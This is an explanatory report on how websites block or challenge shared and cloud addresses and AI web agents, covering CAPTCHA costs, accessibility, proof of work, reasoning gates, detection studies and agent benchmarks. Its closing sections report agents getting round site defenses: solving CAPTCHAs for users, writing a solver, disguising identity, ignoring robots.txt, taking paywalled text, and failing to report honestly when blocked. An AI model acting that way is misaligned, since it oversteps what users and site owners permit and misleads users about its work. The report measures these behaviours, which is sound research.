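Ukraine and Scotland make the fairest comparison because the researchers used the same VPN company in both. Sites showed CAPTCHAs to the Ukrainian connection six times as often as to the Scottish one. Sites may be more suspicious of Ukrainian traffic, but the Ukrainian VPN address may also have had a worse record. Three sites refused the Ukrainian connection for using a VPN or Tor, and none refused the Scottish one for that reason.

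A clean record doesn't help against a country block, because the site's owner has chosen to refuse visitors from that country. The researchers also found 47 local news sites that had begun to refuse visitors from the European Union after its privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Sites would presumably treat a hosted agent as a visitor from the country where its data centre is, so these news sites would refuse an American's agent if it ran in Frankfurt.

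### How websites treat cloud addresses

Hosted agents run in data centres, so they are affected if websites treat cloud addresses worse than home ones. In the table, the cloud connection in South Africa met fewer CAPTCHAs than the home connection in Pakistan. This is slight evidence that websites didn't always treat cloud addresses worse in 2018, but the difference could also be due to country.

In *The Blind Men and the Internet*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2019) crawled 5,000 popular domains at the same time from a university, a cloud data centre, a home and Tor. Only the Tor crawl did markedly worse. But some content from outside companies consistently failed to appear for the cloud crawler, so a page could load and still be incomplete.

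That study predates the rise of AI agents and the recent tightening of defenses against AI companies' crawlers. *Detecting Bot Detection* reports a newer crawl of 10,000 sites, run entirely from one German cloud company in early 2026. In that crawl, 282 sites refused every browser configuration they responded to, without sending a page that identified a bot-detection company. The researchers thought some of these sites might block the cloud company's network, but others might have blocked Germany or had a fault. There was no matching crawl from a home connection, so the figure can't show how much more often sites now refuse cloud addresses than home ones.

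Cloud traffic also includes a lot of human activity. Hsu and colleagues attributed 12% to 14% of traffic from heavily shared IPv4 addresses to cloud networks. Most of this cloud traffic came from addresses that sent many different browser names, which suggests that people were browsing through proxies. About a fifth came from addresses that sent a single software name, and was probably generated by programs acting at a user's request.

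One of these programs fetched pages for a popular AI search engine. Its traffic rose and fell smoothly over the day, as people's traffic does, because people's questions triggered it, while search engines' crawlers ran constantly or in bursts. A security company with enough data could therefore recognise that a cloud address is serving many people, even if it can't identify any of them.

A website that blocks a range of cloud addresses can also block unrelated customers. The risk is greater with IPv6, the successor to IPv4, because it has so many addresses that websites tend to block them in large groups. A draft internet standard, Gasser's *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (2025), warned that such a block can cut off several customers' virtual machines at once.

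### Higher limits for shared addresses

A higher limit for shared addresses helps when an address is moderately busy. In Cloudflare's example, the limit rises from 10 requests a second to 100, but that factor of ten is only a guess at how many people are active. If 5,000 people each make one request every ten seconds, they send 500 a second, five times the raised limit.

The higher limit also helps abusers. A script that could make 10 requests a second from an unshared address can make 100 from a shared one, and doing so leaves none for the other users. The website can't block only the script unless it can tell the users apart. A higher limit also doesn't help when a blocklist or a country rule blocks the address entirely.

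Cloudflare announced adjustments of this kind in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021). It had recognised about 500,000 shared addresses and planned to raise their limits by a "conservative" factor so that attackers could not evade the limits. Four years later, its researchers found that websites still limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses. The factor may have been too small, or the system may have missed many shared addresses.

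Internet providers could publish how many customers share their addresses, so that websites wouldn't have to guess. Gasser, Bush and colleagues (2026) completed a standard for doing this in May. In an example from IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, a provider states that 4,000 customers share a block of 256 addresses, or about 16 customers per address. A website could set its limit accordingly. Hsu and colleagues were unsure whether many providers would adopt the standard.

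Blocklist publishers also want this information. Spamhaus' *The conundrum that is the modern use of NAT* (2024) says that carrier-grade NAT hides spammers among other customers, and asks providers to disclose where they use it. But the effect of disclosure depends on how reputation companies use the information. Miller's company had explained its address sharing to one of them before the databases labelled its customers' addresses as proxies.

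## What do CAPTCHAs and other puzzles cost the people who meet them?

A website can show a CAPTCHA to a visitor whose address looks suspicious instead of refusing them. A CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It is milder than a refusal as long as people who are wrongly suspected can pass it, but it also has to stop programs to be useful.

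### What each test assumes

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which people could once read much better than software could. By 2014 software could read them with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Google's reCAPTCHA, by far the most common service, switched to photographs, and visitors now pick out the squares that contain, say, a bus. Other companies ask visitors to slide a puzzle piece into a gap or turn an object the right way up. People who can't see the picture may get an audio version, usually letters or digits spoken over noise.

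The second version of reCAPTCHA starts with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Ticking the box proves little, since Google's software mainly judges the visitor's browser and behaviour. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) lists some of what the software collects, including mouse movements, recent Google cookies and browser plug-ins. (The document is a draft by a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, which sets many of the web's standards but has not endorsed the draft.) Visitors who look suspicious then get a picture puzzle. Invisible tests skip the box and give the site a score for each visitor, much like Cloudflare's bot score.

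Behavioural tests rely on a person's browser looking ordinary. People who block cookies, browse in private mode, or use a keyboard instead of a mouse may therefore fail them.

### How long people take

Searles and colleagues visited 200 popular websites, once each with Chrome and Tor Browser, and looked for CAPTCHAs while trying to create accounts. They found reCAPTCHA on 68 sites, sliders and distorted text on 14 each, invisible tests on 12 and games on 9. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers did not try everything a visitor could do on each site.

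The researchers then paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Another 400 people completed a follow-up study on giving up. The table compares people's results with bots' results. The ranges reflect different difficulty settings and versions of a test.

| Type of test | People's average time (seconds) | People's success | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' success |
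|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Pictures (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Pictures (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Games (Arkose Labs) | 18–42 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |

The researchers took the bot figures from attacks that other teams had published between 2013 and 2021. These attacks usually relied on software built for one kind of test, so the figures show that a determined attacker could beat these tests, but not that an average bot would.

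For the checkbox, "success" means that Google let the person through without a picture puzzle, so between 15% and 29% of people had to solve one. For distorted text, the researchers counted how often at least two of three people gave the same answer. Agreement rose to between 73% and 93% when they ignored capitalization.

Half of the 1,000 participants knew that the study was about CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account-creation forms, and took 27% longer on average to solve the CAPTCHAs. This suggests that studies that just ask people to solve CAPTCHAs underestimate the delay in ordinary use. Older people were also slower, by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age. At that rate a 70-year-old would take 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old, though only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or over.

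In the follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up (30%). The rate was 21% (54 of 254) among those who knew they had come to solve CAPTCHAs and 38% (120 of 320) among those who thought they were testing account forms. Doubling the pay for the account forms cut the number who gave up from 81 to 39.

A shop would probably lose less than 30% of its customers, because someone who wants to buy something has more reason to persist than someone earning 75 cents for ten dull forms. The study also had no group that filled in the forms without CAPTCHAs, so some of the people who quit may have done so because of the forms.

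### The estimate of 819 million hours

For a later study, *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added reCAPTCHA v2 to a real service that students at the University of California, Irvine, used to create accounts and recover passwords. Over 13 months, 3,625 people solved 9,141 tests, and they learned only afterwards that the researchers had timed them.

The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and the picture puzzle 10.3 seconds. The average over all tests was 3.53 seconds, because about 80% of visitors needed only the checkbox. These times are probably close to the best people can manage, because most of the participants were young, many were on the university's own network, and the researchers had chosen Google's easiest setting.

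The researchers also estimated how much time humanity had spent on reCAPTCHA, assuming 100 million tests a day throughout:

- The first version, with distorted text, ran for five years. That makes 183 billion tests at 9.8 seconds each, or 497 million hours.
- The second version had run for nine years. That makes 329 billion tests at 3.53 seconds each, or 322 million hours.

The total is 819 million hours. The study's introduction attributes all of it to the second version, but the calculation shows that this version accounts for less than half.

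The weakest number is the 100 million tests a day. The researchers took it from a 2010 reCAPTCHA help page and assumed it stayed the same for 14 years. They call the estimate a lower bound because use of reCAPTCHA has probably grown.

Cloudflare estimated in a 2021 article, which W3C cites, that humanity wastes about 500 years a day on CAPTCHAs. The Irvine figures for the second version of reCAPTCHA imply only about 11 years a day. Cloudflare used an average of 32 seconds per test, nine times the Irvine average, and its total implies nearly 500 million tests a day, five times the Irvine number. Cloudflare was also proposing a replacement for CAPTCHAs in the article, so it had a reason to favor a high estimate. The two estimates differ by a factor of 45, so nobody can state the worldwide total with any confidence.

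Most people lose a few seconds on each puzzle, but those who can't pass it don't reach the page at all.

### Blind users and the audio version

Blind people often use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. It can't describe a CAPTCHA's picture, because any description that helped a blind person would also help a bot. The W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore allow a CAPTCHA without such a description, as long as the site also offers a version for another sense, which in practice is usually audio.

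A 2009 study by Bigham and Cavender, *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, found that blind participants solved 43% of audio CAPTCHAs on the first try and took 51 seconds on average. The audio tests were also hard for sighted participants, who solved only 39% of them. But sighted people could use visual CAPTCHAs instead, and they solved nearly 80% of those in about 10 seconds.

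Audio CAPTCHAs are hard for blind people partly because a screen reader speaks each character as the user types it, which drowns out the next character in the recording. Bigham and Cavender built controls that let people pause and rewind without leaving the answer box, and first-try success among blind participants rose from 43% to 68.5%.

In *Blind and Human* (2020), Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues asked 67 people with visual impairments to try four new CAPTCHA designs of their own and an imitation of the standard audio CAPTCHA.

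| Design | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: type the characters you hear | 42.9% | 53.6 |
| The same, with two-second pauses | 76.2% | 35.4 |
| Count how often one character occurs | 86.9% | 32.7 |
| Add and subtract spoken numbers | 89.2% | 31.7 |
| Count sounds of one kind, such as birds | 70.3% | 31.1 |

The standard design's result comes from only three recordings, including one that 83% of listeners failed to solve. Still, the gap is large, and the 42.9% is close to what Bigham and Cavender found with real CAPTCHAs 11 years earlier.

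The pauses helped software as well as people. Ordinary speech recognition transcribed six of the nine recordings with pauses, two of the nine arithmetic recordings, and none of the three standard ones. Fanelle and colleagues recommended their designs only for low-risk uses, such as comment forms.

Audio doesn't help everyone who fails the visual test. According to the W3C draft, people who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. Distorted letters are also hard for people with dyslexia, and arithmetic is hard for people with dyscalculia. Most tests are designed for visitors who know English. A test that people routinely fail several times before passing can be a barrier for someone with an anxiety disorder.

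According to the draft, reCAPTCHA also sometimes withholds its audio version and shows a message that the user's computer or network "may be sending automated queries". If a stranger's activity has given a shared IP address a bad rating, a blind person using that address can therefore lose the only version that works for them.

The draft mainly advises testing people less often. It recommends starting with measures that visitors don't notice, such as a hidden form field that only a bot would fill in, and using a CAPTCHA only if these fail. It supports tokens that let one passed test count for many later visits. It also favors invisible tests over puzzles but warns that these tests may collect a lot of personal data.

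### Whom the tests stop in 2026

In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (January 2026), Ding, Wan and colleagues tested seven audio CAPTCHAs on five AI models and 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. The models solved between 70% and 97% of Google's audio CAPTCHAs, while people solved 23% on their first attempt.

The 23% figure understates how well people did. Three people tried each recording, and the researchers kept only the worst result, so a recording counted as solved at the first attempt only if all three people managed it. If each person had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 62%, because all three would then succeed roughly 23% of the time. Every model still did better than 62%.

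People still did better than all five models on three of the seven audio tests. But none of those models was among the strongest available in 2026, so these results probably understate what current AI can do.

Visual tests are no safer. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) cites research in which general-purpose models that can interpret images solved kinds of CAPTCHA they had not seen before. Attackers can also use an older method, paying people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the tests.

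CAPTCHAs still stop AI agents. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that CAPTCHAs were one of three obstacles on which agents repeatedly failed. An agent may solve the puzzle but fail the behavioural check that accompanies it, and some agents decline to solve CAPTCHAs at all.

CAPTCHAs and similar puzzles still stop simple scripts, but they also stop agents that follow the rules and people who can't see, hear or understand the puzzle. They are least effective against well-funded attackers, who can use a capable model or hire people to solve them.

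Researchers are still looking for something that people can do and models can't. Ding and colleagues reduced speech to a few whistling tones, which people can understand once they have heard the clear version. Every participant passed on the first attempt, and every model tested failed. However, the researchers did not test a model trained on such sounds, and an attacker could train one. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) replaces the puzzle with a thermal image. A test that requires a person to be present would presumably stop any agent whose user was away from the device, even if the agent's task was legitimate.

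### Charging visitors in computing time

Another approach, proof of work, requires every visitor's device to complete a calculation before the page loads, instead of trying to tell people from programs. One person would hardly notice a small calculation, but the calculations would add up for a scraper that makes millions of visits.

Anubis is a free program of this kind. Many open-source projects put it in front of their websites in 2025 to slow down AI companies' crawlers. The server sends the browser some random text. A script in the browser adds a number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The script tries different numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. The server needs only one calculation to check the answer, and then gives the browser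 a cookie that lets it in for a while without another puzzle.

Each digit of the string has 16 possible values, so a puzzle that requires *d* zeros takes 16^*d* attempts on average. Four zeros take about 65,500 attempts and five take about a million. About one in 20 visitors needs more than three times the average.

Proof of work suits many people whom CAPTCHAs exclude, since nobody has to see, hear or solve anything. The W3C draft found no direct accessibility problem with it but warned that it may slow older hardware. Proof of work also requires JavaScript, so it shuts out people who have turned scripts off for security.

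Everyone's device has to do the same number of calculations, but slower devices take longer to finish them. The next table shows the waiting time on three machines, using invented but plausible speeds.

| Machine | Attempts per second | Four zeros | Five zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 20,000 | 3.3 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Laptop | 1 million | 0.07 seconds | 1 second |
| Scraper's graphics card | 1 billion | 0.00007 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

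If the site's owner adds a zero to deter the scraper, the scraper's solving time rises from almost nothing to a thousandth of a second, while the person with the old phone waits nearly a minute and uses up battery. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to proof of work, arguing that attackers with graphics cards or networks of hijacked computers can solve the puzzles cheaply.

The cookie widens the gap because one solved puzzle covers every page downloaded before the cookie expires. Suppose a scraper solves one five-zero puzzle at laptop speed and downloads 1,000 pages in that time. It has spent about a thousandth of a second per page on the puzzle. Someone who opens a single page on the old phone spends 52 seconds, about 50,000 times as long. A hosted agent that starts each errand in a fresh browser has no saved cookie, so it has to solve a new puzzle every time.

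A site can limit the number of pages per cookie, so that bulk downloading requires solving more puzzles. Proof of work is also more effective against careless scrapers. A program that can't run scripts doesn't get in, and one that discards its cookies after each request has to solve a new puzzle for every page. The operator of a small site that is about to collapse under such traffic may reasonably decide to delay some readers to keep the site online. A site can also give harder puzzles to suspicious visitors, as the W3C draft describes, but then people with badly rated IP addresses get the harder puzzles, and some of them will also have old phones that solve puzzles slowly.

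### Puzzles for language models

Kumar and colleagues designed "reasoning gates" to place a burden specifically on AI agents. Every such agent relies on a language model, which produces text in small units called tokens, and each token takes computing time or money. The gates are word puzzles that make the model produce many tokens before the agent can enter a site.

The puzzles are a kind of rebus. To make one, the system picks a random word and a subject area, and a language model turns them into clues. The solver works out each clue from general knowledge and combines the results into an answer. The site prepares the puzzles in advance and checks answers against stored solutions. The researchers considered existing puzzles but found that coding problems were hard to check safely and advanced science questions took experts too long to write.

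Solving the puzzle gates took up to 9.2 times as much computing as generating them. A small model, o3-mini, could write puzzles that slowed down larger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7. On a test website, an agent called Browser Use solved all the gates in two to five minutes, while human participants took 11 minutes to solve only some of them.

A ratio of 9.2 is modest compared with proof of work, where the visitor may do 65,500 calculations for each one the server does. If a puzzle costs a site a tenth of a cent to make, a million puzzles would cost the site $1,000 and the agents that solved them up to $9,200. That might deter a small scraper, but an AI company that badly wanted the pages could afford it. An attacker could also use up the site's supply of puzzles at almost no cost by requesting them and never solving them.

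For a person with one errand, the delay would matter more than the cost, which would be less than a cent. At the speeds the researchers measured, an agent that compared prices at ten shops, one after another, would spend 20 to 50 minutes on puzzles. Newer models may be faster, but a site can make its puzzles harder in response.

The burden would again differ from one user to another. A company that runs models on its own hardware probably pays less per token than a customer who buys them at retail. Someone who runs a small model on a home computer might wait much longer than a subscriber to a leading service, or fail to get in. Kumar and colleagues wanted weaker but legitimate agents to be able to pass, and sites can lower the difficulty to let them. If a site can't tell those agents from scrapers, lowering the difficulty also makes it easier for scrapers to get in.

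Reasoning gates also depend on bot detection. People do so badly at these puzzles that a site can't show them to everyone, so it first has to decide which visitors are agents. A person whom the detector mistakes for an agent would face a puzzle far harder than any ordinary CAPTCHA.

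## How often are AI agents stopped, and can websites tell good ones from bad?

A defense aimed at AI agents works only if the website can recognise them. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers sent crawlers to thousands of websites and counted refusals. Others gave agents everyday tasks and recorded where they failed, or built test websites to learn what reveals that a visitor is an agent.

### Crawls of home pages

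For *Detecting Bot Detection*, researchers at the University of Bamberg crawled 10,000 sites, visiting only the home pages, with Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. They counted a "soft block" when a site returned an error code for "forbidden", "too many requests" or "service unavailable".

| Browser | Sites that loaded | Soft blocks | Soft blocks as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
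| Chromium, no window | 5,550 | 1,521 | 21.5% |
| Chromium, with window | 6,435 | 721 | 10.1% |
| Firefox, no window | 6,462 | 678 | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with window | 6,457 | 677 | 9.5% |

Of all 10,000 sites, about 7% blocked each of the last three browsers and 15% blocked Chromium without a window. The shares in the table are higher because they exclude sites that failed to load for other reasons, such as a missing server, which numbered more than 2,000 for each browser.

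An error code can also come from an overloaded or badly configured server, so the researchers looked more closely at the 1,554 sites that had blocked at least one browser. On 919 of them (59%), the response showed signs of a known security company or CAPTCHA. Another 353 (23%) blocked some of the browsers but not others. The researchers attributed the blocking in both groups, 82% of the total, to bot detection. For the second group, this is an inference, since a server can fail during one visit and recover before the next. But 334 of those 353 sites blocked Chromium running without a window, and random faults would not affect one browser so consistently.

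Blocking rates varied widely with the company delivering the site, but hardly at all with the site's popularity. On Cloudflare's network, 37% of sites blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% on Akamai's, 16% on Amazon's and 5% on Google's. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for customers on its free plan, whereas Amazon sells it as an extra. An agent's chance of getting in therefore depends partly on which company delivers the site, something its user has probably never considered.

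These rates add up over an errand, even if they look low for a single page. Suppose an agent has to check ten shops, and each has an independent 7% chance of refusing it. The chance that all ten let it in is 0.93^10, or 48%. With a 15% chance of refusal at each shop, it falls to 20%. In practice refusals would cluster, because shops that share a security provider tend to make the same decision.

Blocking may have increased over time. *Detecting Bot Detection* cites a 2020 study that also used Chromium without a window and found that 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked crawlers. The two studies used different lists of sites, so the 2.9% and 15% figures are only roughly comparable.

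The crawl also had no human baseline, so some of the sites that refused it might have refused a person on the same connection too. It would have missed any block page that a server sent as a normal page, and any site that loaded with false or missing content. Its browsers never searched, logged in or bought anything, so the results apply to agents only indirectly.

### Further into the site

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) included two AI agents in a crawl of 2,000 popular sites. Between July and October 2026, the researchers sent several kinds of automated visitor to the sites and tried to load up to ten pages on each. Four ordinary crawlers followed links in a fixed order, while the two agents used a small AI model to decide where to click. One agent used the open-source program Browser Use, and the researchers built the other themselves. They also recorded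 26 people browsing some of the same sites.

The sites denied agents access to 5.3% to 8.1% of front pages, about the same as the 6.0% to 8.1% they denied to crawlers.

The difference appeared on later pages. On sites where a visitor attempted at least six pages, the ordinary Chromium crawler was denied on 0.2% of front pages but on 10.4% of the next five. The front-page rate is so low because a crawler denied there rarely finds five more pages to try. The rate rose by 4.9 percentage points for the ordinary Firefox crawler and did not rise for the two agents. People were denied on at most 0.4% of the later pages that they and the automated visitors had both opened.

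The agents' low rates probably come from their control software, since neither of them steered the browser with the standard automation software that the ordinary crawlers used. When the researchers gave the Chromium crawler different control software, the increase shrank from 10.1 points to 1.8, although no AI model was involved. The agents' low rates therefore don't show that websites recognised them and let them in, and an agent built on the standard software might do as badly as the crawlers.

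Hidden challenges were a poor guide to refusals, because the agents faced the most challenges but few refusals. The researchers found these challenges on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages, compared with 2% to 11% of the crawlers' pages and 9% to 12% of people's.

A crawl like this reflects an agent's experience better than a count of home pages does, but the agents opened public pages without logging in and had no task to complete. The researchers counted only two error codes as denials, so these rates would exclude a visitor stuck at a CAPTCHA on a page that had otherwise loaded.

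### Agents on real errands

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models 153 errands on 144 live websites, including shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Every model used the same agent program, OpenClaw. Software intercepted the last request of each errand so that no agent placed an order or sent an application. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the errands, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. There were 68 errands that no model completed.

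One errand was to find a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto for under $3,500 a month on the property site Zillow and submit a rental application. When the model GLM-5 opened Zillow, it had to press and hold a button to confirm that it was human. It tried and failed, and Zillow also denied it access to the rentals page. GLM-5 correctly identified the test as a way to stop automation, but it kept trying. It eventually went to a different rental site, typed in a search and stopped. After nearly 12 minutes, it had not chosen an apartment or applied for one.

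The researchers also read through 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and noted the causes. Some failures had more than one.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Anti-bot defense | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong product | 4 |
| Repeated the same actions until time ran out | 3 |
| Invented personal details | 2 |

Anti-bot defenses played a part in 31% of the 26 sampled failures. The model failed 102 errands, so if the sample was typical, these defenses affected about 31 of them, or about one in five of all errands. Because the sample is small, the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%.

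The test's design could make this estimate too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues left out errands that required a code sent to a phone or an identity document check, which would have stopped more agents. However, each agent started in a browser with no history, which may look more suspicious than one someone uses every day. The test included only errands that people had completed, so their success on all 153 does not show that people never meet such obstacles.

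Models released since this test will presumably choose the wrong product less often, but better reasoning alone does not stop websites from blocking them. Blocking may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

Anupam and colleagues collected user complaints in 2025 by asking 98 people to submit their own tasks and comment on the steps the agents took. CAPTCHAs and other verification problems came up in 15 of about 220 comments, or 6.9%. The share of tasks that failed can't be calculated from this figure, because the comments were about individual steps and one CAPTCHA can end a task in which every earlier step went well.

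### What benchmarks leave out

Many published success rates are poor evidence of how often agents are blocked, because the testers avoided blocking or did not report it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 web tasks. The task set's creators had tried to exclude sites that show CAPTCHAs, but some of the remaining sites, including Amazon, have since begun to show them occasionally.

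Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results on these tasks. A CAPTCHA counted as a failure in three of them, and the other eight included no explanation of how CAPTCHAs were handled. Some companies also removed tasks. The makers of Browser Use dropped 55 tasks they considered impossible and reported 89% success on the other 588. If the 55 had counted as failures, the success rate would have been about 81%. Akkil and colleagues thought many of the 55 were difficult but not impossible, and nobody has published how many involved an agent being blocked.

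They then wrote a stricter version of the test and ran it on Operator, an agent from OpenAI. It completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the older version. Results ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Blocking probably explains little of the shortfall, because the new rules let a person solve any CAPTCHA and let the agent start again after a block. These rules make sense for comparing agents' abilities, but an agent left to work alone would probably complete fewer than 68.6% of the tasks.

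*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deliberately put obstacles in front of agents. It used an artificial web of 161 sites and 225 requests, each with a link to the page that held the answer. Each request had three versions. In the first, the page loaded normally. In the second, an obstacle blocked the page, but a legitimate copy or another version existed elsewhere. In the third, the page was blocked and no legitimate alternative existed, so the correct response was to stop and tell the user why. Across 13 models, average success fell from 89.4% without an obstacle to 43.7% with one.

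The study is a good measure of how agents behave after a refusal, but that fall is not an estimate of how much blocking harms users. Every task in the second and third versions had an obstacle, whereas most real pages load. The obstacles also included dead links, outdated pages and paywalls, which stop people as well as agents. Liu and colleagues had also planted misleading lookalike pages in the search results. In a separate test with 180 recorded obstacles from real websites, the models succeeded 63.4% of the time.

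### What gives an agent away

Wang and colleagues tested whether a website could recognise agents by their browser traits or their behaviour. They built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

The researchers recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They trained software on 80% of the sessions to identify the visitor as a person or one of the seven agents, then tested it on the rest. The table gives the software's F1 score, which combines the share of sessions given a label that were labeled correctly with the share of sessions belonging under that label that the software found. A perfect score is 1.

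| Features used | F1 score, seven agents and people |
|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

Browser traits were less useful than behaviour for telling agents apart because some agents share them. On a Mac, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use produced the same browser fingerprint. They still behaved differently, since each enters text and scrolls in its own way.

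The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The software was tested on the same seven agents and three tasks it had been trained on. It could assign only eight labels, so a new agent, or a person using dictation software, would have been given one of them. About 110 of the test sessions were human, and even with no mistakes on those, the true error rate for people could be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million human visits. The students were also probably more alike than the visitors to a public website.

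A website can check browser traits as the page loads, but it also has to wait for the visitor to act before it can analyse behaviour such as typing. An agent's developers may change how it behaves in any update, so a site would need to keep collecting new examples.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, looked for traits that a website could use on a single visit, without watching behaviour. From January to May 2026 they ran nine protected test sites and one without protection. The protected sites used these defenses, alone or in combination:

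- a robots.txt file, in which a site lists the pages that programs should leave alone and which programs are free to ignore
- a filter that refuses visitors whose User-Agent header names a known bot
- two CAPTCHA services, one of them Google's reCAPTCHA
- Anubis, the proof-of-work program
- Cloudflare's free tools, including Turnstile, which tests the browser silently

The researchers sent 12 automated tools to the sites, six of them AI agents. To succeed, an agent had to get past the defenses and submit a short form with a code from the live page, which showed that it had not used a stored copy.

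Some agents got past every defense, but the researchers could still distinguish all six from people and from one another by combining the internet address, encryption handshake, headers and browser traits. Wang and colleagues had found browser traits alone insufficient, so the additional network information may explain the better result. The human data came only from the researchers' own machines, so the study can't show how often such a method would mistake an ordinary person for an agent.

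Features meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to recognise. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported the same altered time zone and screen size on different computers, which set it apart from the other local agents.

The defenses websites use do not yet match what these researchers achieved. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. Websites may improve quickly, since the information is available to them and many sites in the Bamberg crawl already check for automation without blocking it.

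### The purpose of a visit

Recognising an agent shows which program is visiting a website, but not what the user wants. Wang and colleagues describe their method as detecting agents "regardless of intent". Their software learned to tell Comet from Manus using labels that did not distinguish customers from fraudsters.

A hypothetical ticket site receives 1,000 visits from one brand of agent. In 990 of them, the user wants seats for family or friends. In the other ten, a reseller wants as many seats as possible. The same program makes all 1,000 visits, and it types and scrolls the same way each time. A perfect agent detector would flag every visit as an agent's but wouldn't help the site find the ten resellers. If the site blocked the agent, 99% of the users it turned away would be ordinary customers.

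The site could learn more from what each visitor does, such as how many seats one account or payment card buys. But the site gets much of that evidence only after it has let the visitor in, and a visitor who just reads pages may leave none.

A rule against one program can affect a great many people. Wang and colleagues list a paying user base of 50 million for OpenAI's two agents.

A site that can reliably identify a program can give it its own speed limit or let it read but not buy. The same rule still applies to everyone who uses that program.

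### What agents do after a refusal

Agents respond to obstacles in very different ways. Anupam and colleagues wrote 220 travel tasks for Expedia, which reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA, and gave the tasks to five models from 2025. They listed 14 tactics that agents used in response to the CAPTCHA, from reloading the page to going to a different travel site. An AI model then read the agents' logs and recorded which tactics each agent used.

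| Model | Tasks in which it switched to another site | Tactics used at least once, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 5% | 14 |

An agent that switches sites respects the refusal, but it may not give users what they asked for. For example, someone with an Expedia voucher can't use it elsewhere. The o4-mini agent stayed closer to the instruction but tried every tactic on the list, including some meant to get around the site's defenses. The researchers considered this variety a strength, but a website's owner would probably see it as a reason for stronger defenses.

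In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to CAPTCHAs inconsistently. It correctly identified one on PayPal as the obstacle, but on the document-editing site Overleaf it spent part of its time writing a program to solve one. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit on 69 of its 153 errands, while GPT-5.4 typically gave up after about three minutes.

Liu and colleagues measured such behaviour against a fixed set of rules. An agent broke the rules if it solved a human-verification test on the user's behalf, ignored a robots.txt file, extracted text from behind a paywall or disguised its identity. It was allowed to ask the user for help, for example with logging in. The researchers did not tell the agents these rules, so they could see what each model would do by default. The table shows results for five of the 13 models on the obstacles recorded from real websites.

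| Model | Tasks in which it broke a rule | Found a legitimate alternative when one existed | Reported honestly when none existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next | 6.9% | 77.3% | 57.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.6% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 11.7% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.1% | 80.7% | 47.8% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 42.1% | 71.6% | 22.2% |

Across all 13 models, agents broke a rule in 17.7% of these tasks and in 11.0% of the tasks on the artificial web. They rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could remove the obstacle.

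Some agents put extra load on websites after a refusal. On the artificial web, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took more than 37 steps on average when no legitimate answer existed, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol took fewer than ten. Repeated attempts can resemble the abuse that the defenses are designed to detect.

### Do agents that obey the rules get worse access?

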